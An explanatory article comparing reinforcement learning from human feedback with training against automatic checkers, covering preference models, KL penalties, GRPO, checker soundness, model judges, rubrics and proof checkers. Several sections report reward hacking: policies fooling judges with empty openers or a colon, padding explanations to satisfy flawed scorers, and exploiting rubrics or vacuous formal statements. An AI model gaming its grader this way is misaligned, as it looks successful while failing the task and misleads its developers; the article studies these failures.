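# Verifiable rewards and learned preference models: whether automatic checking makes a new kind of AI training

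## How models are trained from human preferences and from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways to further train a language model that can already write fluent text. In both, the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In RLVR, it comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with a stored one or by running tests on its code. Since late 2024, developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning from RLHF to RLVR. Researchers disagree about whether this has created a new kind of training or only replaced one imperfect score with another.

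### Pretraining, policy and reward

In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers run a neural network over a large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

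Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Eight samples from the policy will usually be eight different responses. Training gives each response a reward and subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy typically earns on that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the response's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, but the policy must sometimes produce a good response by itself, because training can only shift probability among responses that the policy samples.

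### Training against a preference model

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), most later pipelines follow the same three stages. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to learn to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a less preferred response.

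The pairs serve to train a second network, the preference model (also called a reward model). It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction about people:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. To fit the network, engineers minimize −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the pairs. If the network scores the winning response 1.6 points below the losing one, it gives the labeler's actual choice a probability of 17%, and the loss is 1.78. If the winning response is instead 1.6 points ahead, the loss is 0.18.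 Adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Preference models are far from perfect at predicting people's choices, partly because people disagree. Labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Models trained on some of the labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and the other labelers' choices with 70%.

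People take no part in the third stage. The policy answers about 31,000 new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy while limiting how much each update can change it. A network replaces human judges because they are expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to judge directly.

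The preference model's score is a proxy reward, a quantity that training raises but that can differ from what the designers want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people optimize a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. In reinforcement learning, this happens as reward hacking, where a policy gets a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task. Christiano and colleagues used the example of a robot that is supposed to clean a table. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function will often favor behavior that scores well without satisfying anyone. For instance, a robot rewarded for a clear camera image might throw a cloth over the dirty plates.

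The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Instead of maximizing reward alone, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the frozen copy does. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, or about 2.3, and the coefficient β sets the charge per unit. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. The reasoning is that a preference model has learned from text resembling the starting model's output, so its scores deserve less trust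 the further the policy moves from there. The penalty does nothing to correct the scores themselves.

### Training against a checker

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) defined RLVR by replacing the preference model in the objective above with a verification function. They kept the rest of the objective, including the KL penalty. Their function returned 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other; most later work uses 1 and 0.

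The pipeline begins with tasks that can be checked automatically. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. The policy then writes responses, and a program called the checker accepts or rejects each one by a fixed rule. In mathematics, the checker typically looks for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, and does not evaluate the steps that led to it. In programming, it runs the code against unit tests, small trials with known correct outputs.

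The remaining step is the update. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, an extra network that learns to estimate expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The standard version also divides by the spread:

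advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

When rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation within a group depends only on how many responses pass. If k responses out of G are correct, it is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the size of the update on a prompt scales with this standard deviation. The update is largest when half the responses are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong, because there is then no difference in reward to learn from. On Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update for this reason. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight responses will be wrong about two times out of three. Developers therefore spend much effort on finding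 problems of medium difficulty, or sample more responses per problem.

Both RLHF and RLVR can use either PPO or GRPO. Tülu 3 ran PPO against its checkers, and GRPO works just as well on a preference model's scores. The KL penalty also varies among RLVR systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, set β to 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the current policy every 400 steps so that the policy could keep changing. Other teams drop the penalty altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training a model to use tools for mathematics.

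### One prompt through both pipelines

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The correct answer is 408. The policy writes eight responses, and a checker and a preference model each score them. The scores below are invented. For ease of comparison, both sets of advantages use the group formula and omit the KL penalty.

| Response | Checker | Advantage | Preference score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
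| 1. Clear working, 408 | 1 | +1.29 | 2.2 | +1.52 |
| 2. Only "408" | 1 | +1.29 | 0.2 | −1.02 |
| 3. Muddled working, 408 | 1 | +1.29 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| 4. Clear working with a slip, 398 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.8 | +1.02 |
| 5. Clear working with a slip, 418 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.6 | +0.76 |
| 6. Working reaches 408, final line has 480 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.2 | +0.25 |
| 7. Only "328" | 0 | −0.77 | −0.2 | −1.52 |
| 8. "About 400" | 0 | −0.77 | 0.4 | −0.76 |

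With the checker's rewards, the group mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct response therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and an incorrect one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The update makes the three correct responses more likely by the same amount, whether their working was clear, muddled or absent. Response 6, which did the multiplication correctly but miscopied the result, gets the same −0.77 as a response that gives only a wrong number.

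The preference scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.79. Both pipelines reward response 1, but training on these scores would also make the tidy wrong answer, 398 (response 4), more likely and the bare correct answer (response 2) less likely. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 1.6-point gap between these two responses gives a predicted 83% chance that people would choose the wrong one. This prediction assumes that labelers skim. Labelers who redid the sum would choose differently, and a preference model trained on their choices could well score response 4 near the bottom.

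The checker also stops providing a training signal sooner than the preference model does. If training continues until all eight responses end in 408, the checker gives each one a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and this prompt has no further effect on the policy. The preference model will still score a neat solution above a muddled one. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, tiny differences produce advantages as large as big differences would, whether they reflect real quality or noise in the network.

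### From 2017 to 2026

Modern preference learning dates from June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement nobody knew how to specify as a formula. InstructGPT brought the method to general-purpose language models in March 2022. Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

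Training language models on whether their answers were correct is nearly as old. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, traces it to methods from 2022 and 2023 that rewarded chains of reasoning ending in the right answer, although these methods either did not scale far or reduced the models' general ability. The turning point came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning and reported that it solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement did not specify where the reward came from, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted at the time that OpenAI had published little about the training. Later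 accounts, including Lambert's, treat o1 as the first successful use of RLVR at scale.

Tülu 3 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth", but a unit test can accept many different correct programs, so there may be no single true answer to compare them with.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published training method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and their format. At each step it wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and over 10,400 steps its accuracy on the same olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek kept the automatic checks for mathematics and code and added preference models for helpfulness and safety,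 which it used only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, which draws on interviews with 18 people in the industry, reports that by January 2026 such training had become central to how the leading AI companies build their models. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with tasks and an automatic grader. According to a press report cited in the FAQ, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Some smaller developers now use only automatic checkers for their reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data, so there was no need to train a preference model whose noise might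 overwhelm the training signal.

Lambert writes that reasoning models still undergo a large amount of RLHF. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, advises engineers to make tasks checkable whenever they can and to keep learned rewards for work that mostly can't be checked, such as open-ended help. The two pipelines can also overlap. Barber and Denain found that the grader in a 2026 environment may be a unit test or another language model that scores the attempt against a written list of criteria.

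## What makes a reward verifiable

Writers on RLVR disagree about what "verifiable" requires. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), asks only that a model can start a new attempt at the task, make many attempts, and get an automated score for each. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sets stricter conditions. People must agree on what a good solution is, each check must take seconds, many checks must be able to run at once, the scores must track quality closely, and solutions should be easy to rank by quality. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* accepts any reliable form of verification, including checkable outcomes, code execution and formal validation.

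A preference model meets all of Karpathy's conditions but not all of Wei's, because people often disagree about which response is better and the model's scores only roughly match their choices. By Karpathy's definition, but not Wei's, OpenAI was already training against a verifiable reward when it built InstructGPT.

### Four properties

The word "verifiable" conflates four properties. A reward is *automatic* if a program scores the response without a person looking at it. It is *fixed* if the same response would get the same score at any point in training. It is *scalable* if it is practical to compute millions of times. It is *faithful* if a higher score means that the response does the intended task better.

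The speed of a check matters because training requires so many of them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. If a person had spent one minute checking each response, the job would have taken about 89,000 hours, or more than 40 working years. People can often make a check quick by doing some work in advance. For example, Wei notes that checking a competition answer is trivial for anyone who has the answer key.

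Each property can hold without the other three:

- A count of user clicks is automatic. But real users must see every response, their tastes change, and a misleading headline can attract more clicks than an accurate one.
- A teacher who counts the words in each essay by hand and deducts a mark for every ten over the limit applies a fixed rule. The work is slow and measures little about the writing.
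- Tossing a coin over each response is cheap. A second toss may give a different score, and neither toss measures anything.
- A long trial of a new diet can be faithful, since it measures whether people's health improves. It would take years, as Wei points out, and the doctors running it may revise their methods along the way.

A reward can also have every other property but take too long to compute. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Schiller (2026) rebuilt all 175,187 files for *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* and confirmed that the final theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis. The build took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and a policy could not learn much from a reward that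 took that long for each response.

### Soundness and completeness

For a yes-or-no reward, faithfulness consists of soundness and completeness. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a response that fails the intended task, and *complete* if it never rejects a response that succeeds. An accepted response that fails the task is called an accepted error, or false positive.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separately measures the share of failing responses that a checker accepts (*a*) and the share of successful responses that it rejects (*b*). With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is 1 − *b* for a successful response and *a* for a failing one. The difference, 1 − *a* − *b*, is the share of the true signal that remains. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones,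 which leaves 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which leaves 0.50. The formula treats errors as random. If they depend on something in the response, such as a phrase, a policy can learn to produce it, and the average error rates are then of little use for predicting the effect of training.

Programs that compare answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text will reject one if the other is the stored answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. Rule-based checkers accept about 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where answers can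 be phrased in more ways.

Unit tests more often fail by being unsound, meaning that they accept incorrect programs. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and every test uses a list of odd length. A function that returns the middle element of the sorted list will pass, although it is wrong for even-length lists whose two middle values differ. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Stricter tests can make the opposite error and reject correct programs. In one study in the survey, language models wrote repairs for weak tests, and 62% of the repaired tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

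The same checker can be sound for one task and unsound for another, depending on what the designers want. Suppose a response reaches the correct answer, 408, through two mistakes that cancel out. A checker that accepts it is right if the designers want only the correct number, but wrong if they want valid reasoning.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four properties to rewards that are hard to classify.

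| Reward | Automatic | Fixed | Cheap | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, correctly formalized statement | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Proof checker, wrongly formalized statement | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Unit tests that miss some inputs | Yes | Yes | Usually | On the tested inputs |
| Model that decides whether two answers match | Yes | Yes | Yes | On ordinary responses |
| Frozen preference model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
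| Count of user clicks | Yes | No | No | Loosely |

A proof checker is the strongest case for a sharp boundary. If Lean's kernel works correctly, it accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms. But someone has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the guarantee doesn't cover that translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 warnings from automatic checks of 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems. In 398 cases, a program could certify the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

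Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without any error message. Other faults come from the translation, as in a problem about repeating sequences that included a condition nothing could satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could complete the proof in one line without solving the intended problem. The kernel would be correct to accept that proof, and a policy would earn full reward for it.

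A faithful translation can also carry over an error from the original. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalization, describes an audit in which a GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours looking for flaws in the code. The agent found one formal statement that did not match the published result it was supposed to express, and another that matched exactly but expressed a published result that was wrong.

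In the dispute over the Riemann hypothesis proof, a critic objected that one condition used partway through was defined as "True" and therefore had no content. Schiller replied that an empty intermediate step cannot invalidate a conclusion that the kernel has correctly derived. An empty condition does harm when it is part of the statement being proved, as it was in the problem about repeating sequences.

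Like a set of unit tests, a frozen preference model is automatic and fixed, and it takes little compute to run. It gives the same response the same score every time. Engineers can retrain it on new comparisons while it is in use, but they can also add tests to a test suite. The two differ in how faithfully they can measure what they are meant to measure. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another, so even a perfect preference model would have had no single set of right answers to reproduce.

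Clicks are even further from being a verifiable reward. The program counts them perfectly, but the behavior it counts is unreliable. Calling such a reward verifiable because a program computes it would make the term useless.

### Model judges

Because rule-based comparison rejects many correct answers, some developers instead use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. The judge takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's response as input, and outputs yes or no. Researchers often still call this RLVR because the response is compared with a known answer.

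Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this setup when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

The team then submitted ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 67% of the time. The strongest commercial models of the period accepted fewer, with GPT-4o at 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet at 12% and o1 at 6%. Larger judges did not always make fewer errors, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 13%, far less than the 72-billion-parameter version.

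The same judges perform well on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a public test of answer checking, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule-based checker. An engineer choosing by accuracy would pick the judge and get a reward that a colon can earn. The accuracy figure describes the responses that models normally write, but training shifts the policy's responses toward whatever the judge accepts.

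Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem they had found. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples for a judge. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped a great deal in mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate of accepting empty responses on grade-school problems from 88% to zero. But such repairs cover failures already found. Gupta and Joshi describe another team that trained judges to reject a list of deceptive tokens, searched again, and found new ones that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

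### Rubrics

For many tasks there is no reference answer that settles the matter. A good reply to a medical question has to be accurate, complete and clear, and many different replies would do. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular prompt, and have a model judge decide whether the response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

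reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake got 0.9. An invented rubric for "How do I stop a nosebleed?" might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
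| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions dry air as a cause | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids advising the person to tilt the head back | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **2.2/2.9 = 0.76** | **1.9/2.9 = 0.66** |

Response B leaves out the one instruction that would stop the bleeding, yet it scores only 0.10 lower. Such weights are hard to set well. In a second method, Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10, so the judge decides how much each criterion counts. This method worked best in their experiments.

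Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with a single criterion of weight 1 that is met when the answer matches. This is correct, but the formula doesn't specify who or what decides whether a criterion is met. It could be a program comparing two numbers or a language model assessing a paragraph, and the two can make very different kinds of error.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other language models used reference answers to write the rubrics, each with 7 to 20 criteria. Compared with training on the judge's unaided rating, the best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so that gain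 may partly come from the model learning what the judge accepts. The much smaller gain on the multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, compared the same judge with a panel of three stronger models. In 10.3% of its judgments on medical rubrics, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the response did not meet, and in 6.8% it withheld credit that was due. A typical mistake was to accept a response that did only one of two required things. As training went on, the policy's responses led to more of these mistakes. Among the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

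The rubrics had a second problem, which the stronger judge did not solve. The panel preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 86% of medical prompts when it compared them using the rubric, but it preferred the original model's on 78% when it compared overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's responses were more complete, but they were also less accurate and much wordier. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things a response should contain, while less than 9% went to errors and other things it should avoid.

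Proof checking has the same two sources of error, but they occur at different rates. A bug in Lean's kernel corresponds to a flawed judge, and a wrongly formalized theorem to an incomplete rubric. Kernel bugs are rare enough that people study them individually, while even the stronger judge wrongly gave credit in about one judgment in twenty.

Rubrics can also be more faithful than a simple checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check of only the final answer would miss. A fixed reward is also not always better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at every training step, so that a policy cannot rely on one template that satisfies the whole list. The method still scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the comparison between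 them stays fair.

### An experiment with an exact reward

Studies of model judges usually have to compare one judge with a better one, because nobody knows the true score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute it exactly, for the reasons given as well as for the answer. ("Verifier" is the usual word in the literature for anything that scores a response.)

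The task uses access rules that allow or block actions by a software agent. The rules depend on ten features, such as the tool in use and the destination of the data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can check them all. The policy being trained has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change, and it is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites. It also subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

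Suppose a rule blocks an action because the data is secret and the destination is external, and this pair is the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites both features and six irrelevant ones has a recall (R) of 1 and a precision (P) of 2/8. The combined score, 2PR/(P + R), is 0.4. A scorer that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the explanation a perfect score.

The team degraded the exact scorer in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The model started with a true reward of 0.73.

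| Scorer used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
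| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses outdated rules, with one missing | 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Model judge (Claude Haiku) | 0.09, measured on the training tasks | 0.87 |

Where a table cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs. The sufficiency scorer produced the clearest reward hacking. In one run, its score on new tasks ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell to 0.67, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The recall scorer had the same result for the same reason. The scorer that checked only the decision failed differently, because every response soon had the right decision. All rewards in a group were then equal, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

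The harmless scorers gave individual explanations inaccurate scores but mostly ranked pairs of explanations correctly. That is enough for group-based training, which uses only the differences between scores within a group. For the same amount of misranking, scorers whose scores were too high on average reduced true reward 2.3 times as much as those whose scores were too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3).

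Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and a second model. The sufficiency scorer again lowered the true reward relative to exact training in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The reduction was at most 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the team could not explain the difference. The models were small and the task unusual, so the ordering of the scorers is more reliable than any particular number. The result for the model judge comes from a single run.

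The experiment still poses a problem for defining verifiability as the absence of a learned model. The sufficiency and recall scorers are short, exact formulas with no neural network, yet both were exploited during training. The model judge did about as well as the exact scorer.

### A matter of degree

Checkers and preference models share three of the four properties. Both are automatic, inexpensive to run, and fixed unless someone decides to change them. They differ in faithfulness, which comes in degrees. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking scientific claims, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and human judgment and model opinion near the bottom. Rewards for language models can be ranked the same way. Rubrics and answer-matching judges fall between unit tests and preference models, and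 their exact place depends on the quality of the judge and the criteria.

The one sharp distinction is whether a checker has a guarantee that holds on every possible input. A correct proof checker is sound for its formal statement even on inputs that nobody anticipated, and a program that compares two whole numbers has the same guarantee. No preference model or model judge has one, because its accuracy is an average over the kinds of response on which someone tested it. But the guarantee covers a narrower property than the word "verifiable" suggests, such as whether a theorem follows from axioms or whether a number equals 408. How closely that property matches the intended task is again a matter of degree.

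The useful measure of a reward is therefore how well it ranks the responses the policy will produce during training. Its accuracy on responses from before training can be a poor guide, as it was for the judges that accepted a colon as an answer.

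## The arguments for a change in kind and for continuity

Verifiability comes in degrees, but RLVR could still differ from RLHF in kind. A reward that is only somewhat harder to exploit might allow training runs many times as long, and these might produce models that short runs never do.

Three findings would support calling training against checkers a change in kind. It might fail in ways that training against preference models does not. It might have different limits, so that a model keeps improving long after RLHF would have started to make it worse. Or the methods that keep RLHF safe, such as stopping early or adding a KL penalty, might no longer work. Larger budgets and rewards that are easier to compute would not be enough by themselves, since training could still run into the same problems at a later step. Most of the published argument is about the limits on training.

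### Two objectives with the same optimum

The case for continuity starts from the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues presented RLVR as the existing RLHF objective with one term replaced. For a prompt x and a response y, the two versions are:

| | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | r(x, y), the preference model's score | v(x, y), which is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise |
| Training maximizes | average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) | average v(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) |
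| Optimal policy | π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z | π₀(y) × exp(v(x, y)/β) / Z |

In both cases, each response's probability under the best possible policy is its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other symbols are the same as before.

The proof is short. Write R for either reward and π* for the policy in the bottom row. Taking the logarithm of its formula and rearranging gives

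R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z

The objective is the average of R − β log(π/π₀) over responses that the policy samples. Substituting for R cancels π₀ and leaves

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model and the reward. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the objective is highest when the policy is π*.

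The earlier example, "What is 17 × 24?", shows what the formula does. Treat the eight invented responses as the only possible ones, and let the starting model give each a probability of 12.5%. With a checker that pays 1 for a correct answer, and with the preference scores used before, the optimal probabilities are:

| Response | Checker, β = 0.5 | Checker, β = 0.1 | Preference model, β = 0.5 | Preference model, β = 0.1 |
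|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, 408 | 27.2% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Only "408" | 27.2% | 33.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Muddled working, 408 | 27.2% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Clear working with a slip, 398 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| The other four, all wrong | 14.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 0.2% |

As the penalty shrinks, the checker's optimum spreads evenly over the three correct responses, while the preference model's optimum puts nearly all its probability on one. A reward with two values therefore has a stopping point, because once the rejected responses are gone, moving further from the starting model doesn't raise the reward. If the starting model is right 5% of the time, the stopping point is at a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0. With a preference model, the optimum keeps moving toward the single highest-scoring response. If that response has 200 tokens and the starting model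 gave each a 50% chance, the divergence approaches about 139.

This apparent difference in kind comes from the number of values the reward can take. An engineer could give a preference model the same stopping point by giving a reward of 1 to every score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. A checker that gave higher rewards to faster programs would not have that stopping point. The stopping point also doesn't guarantee quality. If 4% of the starting model's responses are correct and the checker wrongly accepts another 1%, one in five responses at the optimum is an error that the checker accepts.

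Real runs only loosely follow the formula, partly because the algorithms rescale the rewards. Lambert and colleagues used a reward of 10 and a β of 0.05 for their 8-billion-parameter model. Under the formula, these values multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(200), a number with 87 digits, so the optimal policy would practically never answer a training problem incorrectly. The team instead kept an intermediate version of the model, after seeing that average benchmark scores usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. DeepSeek loosened the penalty by replacing the frozen copy every 400 steps. If all 26 of R1-Zero's phases had reached their optimum, the result would have matched that of a single phase with β divided by 26.

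The two methods also overlap in the networks they use. Lambert and colleagues got their best results from training with an automatic checker when they initialized PPO's critic from a preference model.

Still, a shared optimum is weak evidence for continuity, because the same formula holds for any reward, including a coin toss or the result of a game of Go. The formula also describes where training would end if the policy could try every possible response. R1-Zero's training used each question about 1.6 times and sampled 16 responses each time. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any one response had less than a 3% chance of appearing in the roughly 26 responses sampled. The policy has to approach such solutions gradually, by learning from easier problems. How long a run can usefully continue may therefore matter more than its theoretical end point.

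### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy has made the best-known argument for a difference in kind, which is based on the length of training runs. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), posted a month before OpenAI announced o1, he imagines training the Go program AlphaGo by RLHF. People would compare two board positions at a time and pick the one they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, engineers would fit a preference model and train the program to reach positions that the model scored highly.

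Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning. Worse, the program would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that happened to score very high. He writes that the same thing happens to language models, which may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the preference model rates it highly. Engineers can add these responses to the training data, but the policy will find others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, in part because people who can't write a good poem about paperclips can often pick the best of several.

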